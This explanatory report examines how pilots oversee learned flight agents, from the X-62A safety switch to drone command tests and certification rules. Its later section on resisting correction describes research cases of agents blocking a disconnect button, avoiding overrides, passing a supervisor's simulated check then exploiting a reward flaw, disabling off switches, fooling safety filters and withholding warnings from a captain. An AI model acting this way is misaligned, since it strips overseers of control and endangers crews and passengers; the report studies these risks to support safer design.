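The safety pilot can shut off the agent and the simulation at any moment, which returns the aircraft to its normal F-16 controls. This also happens automatically if the aircraft leaves its "safety sandbox", a set of limits the team fixed beforehand. The arrangement is a form of runtime assurance with a person as the backup controller. It depends on keeping the agent's computers independent of the aircraft's own flight-control system. Early flights after the aircraft's upgrade checked that the normal controls still worked. Calspan, a company that worked on the aircraft, says the tests also rely on the aircraft's existing safety systems, which the upgrade left unmodified.

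Kohler reports that no safety pilot had to use the switch during the 2023 dogfights. According to FlightGlobal, the Air Force secretary rode in the front seat while an agent flew in May 2024, and neither the secretary nor the safety pilot touched the controls. The X-62A had made about two dozen AI-controlled dogfight flights by then.

That record is good but short. Even if all 21 of the ACE team's flights had been dogfights and representative of future ones, 21 flights without an intervention would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true intervention rate as high as 13% per flight. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, so the later flights tested a different system from the earlier ones. Kohler's statement covers only the pilots' use of the switch, not any automatic disengagements when the aircraft left its sandbox. A count of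 those would show how often the agents exceeded their limits.

A switch is also of limited use at these speeds. If the two aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they covered 1,760 feet per second and would have closed a 2,000-foot gap in 1.1 seconds. They presumably weren't aimed straight at each other, but a safety pilot who saw the agent turn the wrong way at that range would still have had almost no time to react. At that point the agent has to keep the separation by itself, so the pilot has to decide earlier whether to call off the pass.

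To make that decision well, a pilot needs to trust the agent about as much as it deserves. ACE tried to measure this trust with sensors that recorded test pilots' physical responses as they flew two-seat L-29 jet trainers. The research examined whether pilots would leave a dogfight to the AI while they managed a wider battle. SpaceWar describes the measurements and plans for similar flights in the X-62A, but gives no results.

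The Air Force and DARPA have since put a switch of this kind into more ordinary fighters. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the VENOM programme, which has converted a group of standard F-16s without changing their core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and flips a switch to change between human and AI control. Because VENOM has several aircraft, many more pilots could try this than could fly the X-62A. DARPA did not say how long the changeover takes or what happens if the pilot flips the switch during a hard turn, both of which matter to a pilot taking over.

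### Limits on the agent

ACE's agents had to follow the same training rules that fighter pilots follow in mock combat. These rules are constraints in the same sense as a captain's altitude floor. The Debrief lists avoiding the ground and other aircraft among the agents' safety norms, and quotes James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, as reporting no violations of the training rules. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* attributes the same finding to DARPA.

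ACE trained its agents with rewards, changed the software often and used the sandbox, so it is hard to tell from the public accounts how much each contributed to the clean record. This matters for reusing the result because a sandbox would work with a different agent, but a habit learned in training might be lost in the next round of training.

The training rules are also fixed, whereas a captain adds and removes limits during a flight. A test programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS came closer to the captain's situation in April 2026. Kohler (2026), in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, writes that the Test Pilot School tested "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within operational limits set by their users. The school also installed an outside company's agent on the X-62A. Kohler gives no results and doesn't say whether users set the limits before takeoff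 or in the air.

These results would be useful. Guardrails kept the same aircraft above an altitude floor and out of a closed area, but a human pilot was flying. If HAVE HOLIDAYS applied similar rules to a learned agent, it tested on a real fighter what Molnar and colleagues had tested only in simulation.

### Choosing the task

A pilot who can choose the agent's task has more control than one who can only switch it off. The school's research director said that on the X-62A's early flights, the team prepared several flight patterns and chose which one to run. This resembles calling a play, although the director did not describe any way to adjust a pattern after the agent had started it.

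In a project called HAVE REMY, people directed the AI agent mostly before takeoff. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) describes how students at the Test Pilot School defined a missile-evasion task, helped shape the agent's training, and then flew with it on the X-62A for more than 100 test points (planned manoeuvres or conditions). The agent learned from billions of simulated missions in hours. Engineers could recreate its behaviour on a real flight in simulation and have a corrected version ready within hours. That is fast for retraining, but too slow for a captain who needs to divert during a flight.

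Lockheed Martin also tested algorithms that monitor how closely an agent's behaviour in the air matches its behaviour in simulation. Such a monitor could help someone directing the agent, because a growing mismatch would suggest that its training had become a poor guide to how it would respond. Lockheed Martin presents the project as proof that people can monitor, understand and control agents in real time, but gives no figures for how well the monitors worked or how many test points went as planned.

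In another project, HAVE HEAT, the AI flew the X-62A and also used live data from an infrared sensor to lock on to the target, a decision human operators had made in the 2024 dogfights. The X-62A completed 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

A lock determines which object the aircraft will follow, so whoever makes it sets the goal. If the AI locks on to the wrong aircraft, it may still fly the intercept well, and the pilot won't be able to detect the mistake from how it flies. The pilot would need to see which aircraft the AI had picked and be able to veto the choice without switching off everything else. Neither the magazine nor Kohler mentions such a control. They also don't report how many intercepts the AI attempted, so the 27 successes can't be turned into a success rate.

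### Orders from another cockpit

The U.S. Air Force is developing uncrewed jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside crewed fighters. The service's briefing slides, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, contrast the direct control of older remotely piloted aircraft with the "intent-based commands" used for these jets. A person gives the jet a task, and its software works out how to fly to complete it. One of the jets, Anduril's YFQ-44A, made its first flight in October 2025 without an operator using a stick and throttle, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*.

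The first orders from a fighter went to a stand-in drone, the older General Atomics MQ-20 Avenger. Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) reports that on 21 October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 while both aircraft were flying over Nevada. The tablet worked with a new computer module on the F-22 that can run outside software, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026).

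General Atomics announced a second flight in February 2026 and gave more detail about the orders. *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (General Atomics, 2026) identifies the interface as Autonodyne's Bashi. That spring, according to Autonodyne's account on Business Wire, a pilot used a Bashi tablet in an F-35 to command an MQ-20 on a 3.5-hour flight. General Atomics (2026) reports that the F-35 was parked and that its orders travelled over a data link that used low-orbit satellites.

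An F-22 pilot then commanded a YFQ-44A in early October 2026. Crewed fighters had flown beside both new drone types that summer but had not controlled them (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*).

| Date | Pilot's aircraft | Drone | Reported orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | F-22, in flight | MQ-20 | "Command and control", without details |
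| Announced February 2026 | F-22, in flight | MQ-20 | Perform manoeuvres, adjust waypoints, fly a patrol, respond to an airborne threat |
| Spring 2026 | F-35, parked | MQ-20 | Perform manoeuvres, adjust coordinates |
| October 2026 | F-22, in flight | YFQ-44A | "High-level" directives for manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks |

A ground operator can give orders too. In February 2026, General Atomics' new drone, the YFQ-42A, carried out an operator's commands for more than four hours (Military Times, 2026).

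Adjusting a waypoint changes the goal during the flight, much as a captain does by entering a new destination in a flight management system. An order to patrol leaves more to the software, which uses default settings for the altitude, the direction of the turns and the response to low fuel unless the pilot specifies them. A pilot who doesn't know the defaults may get a patrol that follows the order but is in the wrong place or at the wrong height.

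In its slides, the Air Force also envisages several controllers with different roles, and tactical control from more than one kind of aircraft. A drone that can take orders from two cockpits needs a rule for handling conflicting orders. In each of the fighter demonstrations, one pilot commanded one drone, so none tested such a rule.

### Was the software that obeyed these orders learned?

The part of the MQ-20's software that handled orders was probably not learned. Military & Aerospace Electronics describes the drone's software in the F-35 demonstration as "behavior-based". It turned each command into a behaviour using mission logic, constraints and control laws that engineers had validated in advance. This sounds like conventional software with a set of prepared behaviours, though some of these could contain learned parts. General Atomics says the drone made independent decisions from its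 sensor data in the February flight, but rule-based software can do that too.

It is harder to tell whether the YFQ-44A's software was learned. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the onboard software interpreted and executed the pilot's directives in real time, which either learned or conventional software could do. Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* reports that the aircraft has flown with Shield AI's Hivemind software and Anduril's Lattice, and once switched between them in flight. Shield AI also supplied one of the agents that flew the X-62A in 2022, so it can build agents that fly fighters, but this doesn't show that a learned agent took the F-22 pilot's orders.

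Switching software like this is possible because the Air Force separates two layers. Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* explains that flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely, while mission autonomy decides what it does, and developers can replace mission autonomy without changing flight autonomy. A misunderstood order might therefore send a drone to the wrong place, but the drone should still fly safely on the way. However, two companies' programs might respond differently to the same order, so a pilot who had practised with one could be surprised by the other, even if the button on the tablet looked the same.

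The table sorts the reported flights by the type of directive and by what is known about the software.

| Directive | Agents known to be learned | Drones whose software may be conventional |
|---|---|---|
| Disengage | Flown on the X-62A | No test reported |
| Keep to fixed limits | Flown under ACE's training rules | Limits built in, no results reported |
| Do a chosen task | Flown, with the task prepared before takeoff | Flown, including patrols |
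| Change the goal in flight | No test reported | Flown, by adjusting waypoints |
| Follow a preference, or accept a veto of one step | No test reported | No test reported |

HAVE HOLIDAYS might belong in the second row, but Kohler doesn't say whether the agent was learned. VENOM's switch probably belongs in the first.

The empty cell in the fourth row is the most important one for learned flight automation. In simulation, El Hariry and colleagues changed a learned policy's target altitude during a flight, and the policy followed the new target. In a similar test on the X-62A, the person in the front seat could simply send a new heading or altitude at a moment the developers had not chosen, and record what the agent did.

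DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR) programme may eventually fill this gap. DARPA plans to use the VENOM F-16s to test several AI agents in flight, and expects this work to lead to human pilots commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* adds that AIR will study agents acting on incomplete and uncertain information. So far DARPA has only announced the tests with several aircraft, and the VENOM flights it has reported involved one pilot monitoring one agent.

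### How often did a drone misunderstand an order?

General Atomics' president praised the "flawless execution" of the February mission. The company had been competing for an Air Force contract to build these drones and had paid for a series of such demonstrations itself, so it had a commercial interest in the mission's success. It is also unclear what would have counted as a flaw. None of the published accounts gives the number of orders the pilot sent, or how many the drone misinterpreted, rejected or carried out late.

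The Air Force may well have these figures. Stassis reports that it will use data from the October flight to guide further testing and software integration, and it has obvious reasons not to publish the error rate of a combat aircraft. But outsiders can tell only that pilots have successfully given such orders, not how reliably the drones obey them.

Even a perfect demonstration would not establish that the drone follows orders reliably. If the pilot in the parked F-35 had sent one order a minute throughout the 3.5-hour flight, and the drone had carried out all 210 correctly, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.4%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 would require carrying out about 3,000 orders without an error, which would take 50 hours at the same pace.

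Testers need to measure delay separately. A drone flying at 400 knots covers about 675 feet every second, so if it takes ten seconds to respond to a new waypoint, it will fly more than a nautical mile towards the old one first. Testers could record when the pilot tapped the tablet, when the tablet showed that the drone had accepted the order, and when the drone began to turn. If the drone accepts orders quickly but turns late, the pilot may send the same order again or wrongly assume that the drone has misinterpreted it. Testers would also have to interrupt the data link to find out whether the pilot can tell an order that the drone received but did not follow from one that never arrived.

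Another useful test would be to close an area to the drone and then move its waypoint so that the direct route crosses that area. If the drone took the direct route, it would be following its latest order but violating an earlier one, and a list of successfully executed orders would not show this.

The pilot's workload also matters. Lockheed Martin (2025) calls the cockpit interfaces "simple and intuitive". The Air Force evidently expects to keep using tablets, since its proposed 2026 budget included tablets and cables for F-22s, according to The War Zone. But an F-22 has one seat, so its pilot has to look down at the tablet while flying. The F-35 was parked when its pilot gave orders, so we can't tell from that demonstration how much attention they take up. Commanding several drones would be harder. NASA's ground operators, who weren't flying anything themselves, stopped rerouting other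 aircraft while they helped one in trouble.

Developers could do much of this testing on the ground. D'Urso reports that before the October flight, Anduril had tested control from a crewed fighter in simulations, some with real hardware connected. In such a simulator, a pilot could command a drone while flying an F-22, and sending 3,000 orders would cost very little.

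## Could a learned assistant come to resist or work around correction?

The safety pilot on the X-62A can switch off the AI agent because the switch is separate from the agent. But the switch only helps if the pilot uses it, and a learned policy might come to fly in ways that make the pilot less likely to do so. A small flight controller can't plan to resist a pilot, because it has no model of the pilot. Some training methods can still teach even a simple policy to avoid overrides, and an assistant built on a general language model could in principle plan to resist them.

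### Why avoiding correction can pay

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out what an AI system must do to count as corrigible. The system must tolerate attempts to change it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate the people making those attempts. It should also repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it, and make sure any new systems it builds can be shut down too.

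An agent pursuing a fixed objective usually scores higher if nobody stops it. Suppose an assistant earns one point for every minute it flies the planned route, with 60 minutes left. If there is a 20% chance that the captain is about to disconnect it, its expected score is 48 points. If it could block the disconnect button but would lose 5 points by doing so, it would score 55 for certain. An assistant that always picks the highest-scoring action would therefore block the button. It would do this without any fear of shutdown, and the same reasoning applies to almost any objective that it can pursue only while it is running.

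A penalty for blocking the button would give the agent a reason not to block it. But Soares and colleagues expected a capable agent to look for a workaround the penalty didn't cover, such as another way to influence what people believe.

An assistant with a harmless objective may still resist correction. Clark argues in *The Veto Variable* (2026) that an agent can make an override less likely without hurting anyone. For example, an assistant whose only aim is a safe, punctual flight might leave out a warning that would prompt the captain to take over. The argument applies to agents that treat their objective as settled and see no value in correction.

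Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that such arguments assume a lot about what agents value. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an assistant could favour flying on unless the captain says stop. Thorstad mainly criticises using these arguments to predict a catastrophe, but the point applies to a cockpit too. Engineers can make "stop" an input to a policy, just as they can with an altitude floor, and reward the policy for obeying it.

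### When an override costs reward

Soares and colleagues wrote about a shutdown button, so applying their argument to a cockpit is an inference. A flight policy could learn to avoid correction if developers trained it with pilots aboard and it earned no reward while a pilot was flying. It would then earn more reward by flying so that pilots overrode it less often.

Usually this is what the developers want, because the policy learns to turn more smoothly and keep wider margins. But the same reward could favour drifting off course so slowly that the pilot doesn't notice, or avoiding steep descents, even when one is the right choice, because nervous pilots tend to interrupt them.

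Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a similar problem in a warehouse. A robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person shuts it down and carries it in, only to keep it dry. The robot then earns nothing, so the average reward for going outside falls to 0.5 at most, and the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes.

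Overrides can't bias a policy that developers have frozen before the flight. Orseau and Armstrong likewise see no problem if training finishes before the interruptions begin. But overrides can bias the policy if developers later retrain it on recorded flights that include them.

### Why some learners ignore interruptions

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it ends up acting as though nobody will interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on a small detail of the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

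- **Q-learning:** *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the best action available in the next situation.
- **Sarsa:** *r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), using the action that actually came next.

Here *r* is the reward for the step and *s*′ is the next situation. If a pilot overrides the policy in *s*′, the action taken there is the pilot's. Sarsa therefore lowers its estimate for whatever led to the override, while Q-learning still updates as if the best action will follow.

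In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, the discount factor γ is 0.5 and the agent can earn either 1 or 0.9 per step. Without interruptions, the first option is worth 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2 and the second 1.8. But the first option leads to a place where an operator interrupts the agent at least half the time, and an interrupted step earns nothing, so its value falls to 1.75 or less. Sarsa learns to choose the second option, while Q-learning still chooses the first. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update target uses the action the policy would have chosen instead of the one the operator imposed.

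The proofs for both algorithms assume a finite list of situations and an agent that keeps trying every action in each one. They also require that interruptions sometimes fail during learning, although the chance of failure can shrink towards zero. A pilot could hardly accept an override that sometimes fails, so this kind of learning should take place in a simulator.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. The question matters for aircraft because El Hariry and colleagues trained their most reliable altitude-holding policies with PPO, which is one of these methods.

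### Learning to pass the supervisor's test

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied a broader class of cases in which the action carried out differs from the one the policy chose. The cause might be a supervisor, a safety constraint or damage to the machine. They compared Q-learning, two versions of Sarsa, and evolution strategies, which try out variations of a policy and keep those that receive the most reward.

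In the main experiment, an agent chose between doing a task in simulation and doing it for real. Doing it honestly earned 0 points in simulation and 2 for real, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 in simulation and 3 for real. If the agent chose the real task, a supervisor first ran the agent's policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor aborted the real task, with a penalty of 3 points. A separate experiment tested whether agents would disable an off switch that could keep them from their goal.

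| Algorithm | Task chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour in the real task | Disabled the off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | No |
| Sarsa, using the policy's own next action | Real | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it | No |
| Sarsa, using the action carried out | Simulated | Exploits the flaw | Would exploit it | Yes |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Does the task honestly | Exploits the flaw | Yes |

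In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in the supervisor's simulation and then exploited the flaw in the real task. Evolution strategies favour whatever earns the most reward, and passing the check earned more than failing it, so this behaviour emerged even though the policy had no understanding of supervisors. An aircraft developer who screened policies in a simulator during training could create the same incentive.

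Langlois and Everitt conclude that whether an algorithm disables the switch depends on the objective it ends up satisfying. Researchers had suspected that it depends on whether the algorithm learns about the policy it is currently following, as Sarsa does, or about a different one, as Q-learning does. The two versions of Sarsa rule this out, since both learn about the current policy but only one disables the switch.

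Ignoring overrides has drawbacks too. The Q-learning agent kept trying to exploit the flaw even though the supervisor caught it every time. Langlois and Everitt consider this arguably preferable, because it makes the faulty reward obvious. But a captain would have to correct the same mistake on every flight until the developers fixed it. The algorithms that left the off switch alone also failed to avoid a hazard that made their later actions unreliable. A flight policy trained the same way might not learn to avoid manoeuvres that damage its controls.

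Langlois and Everitt also cite an experiment in which an agent learned to fool a learned filter meant to block its dangerous actions. A safety filter that calculates its margins from equations would probably be harder to fool.

### When should a machine wait for the pilot?

An agent might also accept correction because it expects the person to know something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, propose the action and let the person decide, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

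Suppose an assistant is considering a manoeuvre that it believes is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.

A pilot who never erred would allow the manoeuvre only when it was good, so deferring would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the pilot makes the wrong decision at a rate *e*, deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.1 × 20 × *e* = 9 − 11*e*.

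This is more than 7 only while *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%. Of the 11 points lost, 9 come from the pilot rejecting good manoeuvres. The limit on *e* depends heavily on the assistant's confidence.

| Assistant's belief that the manoeuvre is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Deferring wins while *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 − 13*e* | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
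| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | Never |

The last two rows are worrying because they show how overconfidence can lead the assistant to act without asking the pilot. If the manoeuvre has a 90% chance of being good and the pilot errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 7.9 and acting 7, so the assistant should defer. But if it wrongly puts the chance at 99%, it will calculate 8.9 for deferring and 9.7 for acting, so it will act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct, and an underconfident one won't be much use.

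A single error rate is a simplification. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which favours deferring to them on the decisions that matter most. The game also leaves out the risk of waiting for an answer, which could determine whether the assistant should defer when another aircraft is seconds away.

The off-switch game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains. In a cockpit, the captain may know why the flight has to divert while the assistant has better data on ice. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when each side has information the other lacks, it is sometimes best for the machine not to defer, even to a perfectly rational person. In its example, only the user knows which version of an operating system is running, and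 only the assistant knows which version its code works on. Sharing this information would help in that case, which is another reason for an assistant to show the captain its evidence along with its proposal.

### Refusing a mistaken order

A machine that always obeys will also carry out mistaken orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot which infers what a person wants from their orders, and acts on its best estimate, does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order. If the person sometimes errs, the robot does strictly better, but it has to disobey some of the time to do so.

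The proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. Suppose an assistant's model covers only time and fuel, and the captain orders a route that avoids turbulence but takes five minutes longer and burns more fuel. No weighting of time and fuel makes that route the best, so the assistant treats the order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked relevant factors obeyed less than they should, while irrelevant extra factors made robots obey more. They therefore recommend a richer model and designs that err on the side of obedience. They also suggest that a suitably designed robot should follow nearly all of a person's first orders, so if it rejects many of them, its model is probably missing something.

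In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine should be able to refuse an order only if it can justify the refusal. They propose that a user who accepts liability could overrule a refusal based on the law or on danger to that user, but not one based on danger to others.

This rule is hard to apply to an airliner, where nearly anything that endangers the captain also endangers the passengers. It would let the assistant make the final decision on most safety questions, although regulations make the captain responsible for them. A refusal caused by a faulty sensor would also be a serious problem. For most orders, it seems better for the assistant to object, briefly give its reason, and comply if the captain repeats the order. That fits the default in arbitration, where sustained pilot input prevails.

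### Small controllers and language models

How much of this theory applies depends on what kind of system is flying. A small controller that turns altitude, speed and heading errors into control movements has no model of the pilot and no action that affects the disconnect button. Soares and colleagues say that simple agents are easy to shut down, and that the problem begins when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling its shutdown button or manipulating people.

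However, Langlois and Everitt's simple agents learned to disable a switch without any such reasoning. Those agents could reach the switch, and interruptions during training reduced their reward. Most learned flight policies train in simulators with no pilot to override them, so they have had no chance to learn this behavior. Developers can keep it that way by leaving overrides out of training, or check for it by comparing how a policy flies when overrides are possible and when they aren't.

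A general language-model agent can represent the captain, predict what would make them intervene, and choose what to tell them. Recent agents of this kind usually stop when told to, but *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that none of the seven models tested complied in every scenario. The tests used software agents, so how often a cockpit assistant would refuse to hand over control is still unknown.

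### Three remedies and their weaknesses

Designers could make the assistant indifferent to correction. In the disconnect example, it would receive 60 points whenever the captain disconnected it, the same as if it had flown on. The assistant would then lose 5 points by blocking the button and gain nothing. Soares and colleagues analysed this approach, called utility indifference, and proved that such an agent won't give up any utility to change the chance of a shutdown.

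For the same reason, the assistant won't give up any reward to keep the button working. If reporting a broken disconnect button lowered its score by a hundredth of a point, it wouldn't report it. Indifference can also create an incentive to get the button pressed. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. If it builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, when the agent gets 10 points. The compensation for a shutdown is based on the unpressed cases, so the agent now expects 10 either way. An assistant with this flaw might provoke the captain into disconnecting it whenever the flight was going badly.

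A newer method trains agents to have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad objects that this can make them much less useful. In one example, an agent can end a game after two steps or extend it to five and collect more coins. An agent with no preference about length extends the game only half the time, no matter how many coins it misses by ending early.

The second remedy is to keep the agent uncertain about its objective, as in the off-switch game, so that it treats an override as information. This suits the cockpit because captains often override for reasons that the automation can't observe. But Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that programming errors in the agent's model of the reward can remove its incentive to obey. The assistant whose reward model includes only time and fuel has this problem, since it can't learn about turbulence from any override.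 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that, beyond a certain point, adding uncertainty makes the agent less useful.

The third remedy is to put the override outside the learned part, so that it works regardless of what the agent computes. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) recommends such mechanisms for AI agents in general, and Carey suggests relying on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module. Aircraft already have disconnect buttons that work this way. Soares and colleagues object that it is unwise to build a system that would resist correction if it could, because a sufficiently capable one might find a way around the override.

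That objection is weak for a small flight controller, and a separate disconnect is clearly the best of the three. The disconnect protects less well against an assistant that also chooses which warnings the captain sees, because the captain may never learn of a reason to press the button. Designers would also need to keep the basic flight instruments and terrain warnings outside the learned part.

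## What evidence would certify that a learned assistant obeys?

A separate disconnect button lets the pilot in command stop the assistant, but certification would have to cover the pilot's other directives too. US regulation 14 CFR 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation and gives that pilot final authority over it. If a learned assistant ignores a new destination or stops observing an altitude floor, the pilot loses some of that authority but is still responsible for the flight. Regulators have begun to describe the evidence they would want before approving learned software, but they have not settled how to certify a learned controller for an airliner.

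### Authority and responsibility

Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State, criticised the current arrangement between pilots and automation in a 2026 conference talk reported by Aerospace America (2026). A pilot can delegate authority to automation and take it back, but can't delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. Pritchett said that most automation can't detect its own limits or signal that it needs help. The pilot therefore has to watch for a rare failure, spot it in time and take over at once, often in a situation they have seldom practised. Pritchett thinks people are bad at this, and cites a 1951 report on human monitoring.

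In a 2025 NASA paper, *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues read the same report more narrowly. They point out that it calls people poor *passive* monitors, not poor monitors in general, and that the display or the task may cause bad monitoring. This matters for certification because a safety case that relies on the captain noticing a missed directive is weak if people monitor badly whatever the design. If the design makes a difference, developers can test whether pilots notice missed directives with a particular display.

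Neogi and colleagues also cite data on major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the problem. Captains then have to improvise, so developers will not have anticipated some of the directives that matter most.

### Tracing a requirement to code

Suppose a conventional autopilot must level off before it reaches the floor the pilot has selected. Engineers write this as a requirement and break it into smaller ones, such as the height at which levelling off begins. Programmers write code for each, and testers try values on both sides of every boundary. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, the developer must also trace the code back to the requirements, which exposes code that no requirement calls for.

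EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, explains in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning that engineers rely on a disciplined development process to make software errors sufficiently unlikely. They don't normally put a number on the software's reliability, and regulators don't ask for one.

With a trained network, a reviewer can't trace a requirement to the code that implements it. The code mostly multiplies and adds, and a reviewer can confirm that it does so correctly without learning how the aircraft behaves near the floor. That behaviour depends on thousands of weights that also determine how the aircraft turns and accelerates. Testing every line doesn't help much either, because nearly the same lines run whatever the captain has asked for. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* acknowledges that existing practices don't cover learning from data.

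As a substitute, EASA proposes "learning assurance", which adds evidence about the data and the training. The developer declares the conditions in which the system will operate, then shows that the data represent them and that the trained model handles new cases and small disturbances. For an assistant that takes orders, those conditions would have to include the orders, such as the range of altitude floors a captain might set.

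### How much authority the pilot keeps

EASA's concept paper also sorts learned systems by how much authority the person keeps.

| Level | What the system does | Person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person choose what to do | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the person's direction | Full |
| 2B | Makes and carries out some decisions under supervision, like a virtual copilot | Partial |
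| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person who can step in after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None |

An assistant that suggests diversion airports is Level 1B, and one that flies the diversion is Level 2A or 2B. At Level 2, the pilot must be able to override the system at any time, for instance by going around after it has decided to land. At Level 3A, the person needs this ability only where safety requires it, so a supervisor might have no way to send a safe flight to a more convenient airport.

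A system's level depends on the most independent thing it can do and doesn't change during the flight. An assistant that usually advises but sometimes flies is therefore at Level 2 throughout.

These levels establish who can intervene, but not how well the system follows a directive. A disconnect button could satisfy the override requirement even if the policy ignored every new destination. The developer would have to write a separate requirement for following destinations and find evidence that the system meets it.

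### Where the rules stand in late 2026

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA said it would initially exclude assurance levels A and B for networks trained on labelled examples, and it left reinforcement learning to a later issue of the paper. Assurance levels for aviation software run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure has no effect on safety. A learned controller with full command of an airliner would probably need level A, and many of the policies tested so far were trained by reinforcement learning.

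EASA (2026) released that later issue as a proposal in June, and comments closed on 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. The paper is guidance, and EASA is writing the rules separately. Its first rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. It sets general specifications for trustworthy AI and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that it was due in 2026, but it had not appeared by September.

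The FAA has mostly published plans and research, and doesn't appear to have proposed comparable rules. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that learned systems pose a new challenge for safety assurance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

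Manufacturers would probably rely on a joint standard from SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. The two bodies set up their committee in 2019 and opened a draft for comment in August 2025. They then expected to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is planned for June 2027, so developers of controllers trained this way will have to wait for part of the guidance they need even if the standard appears on time.

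A regulator can also agree on evidence for one product before general rules exist, as New Zealand's regulator did with Merlin's language software. This may be quicker for a narrow function.

### Thirty million directives

If engineers can't trace a directive through the network, they could try to test obedience directly. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, they would need about 3/*p* trials without a failure, as with the 59 air missions.

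Merlin's crews in Alaska changed heading about 14 times per flight, which gives a rough idea of how many flights this would take. The last column assumes ten types of directive given in sequences of three, which makes 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible sequences. Each might fail in its own way.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Flights with 14 directives each | Trials to test 1,000 sequences separately |
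|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 210 | 3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 21,000 | 300 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 2.1 million | 30 billion |

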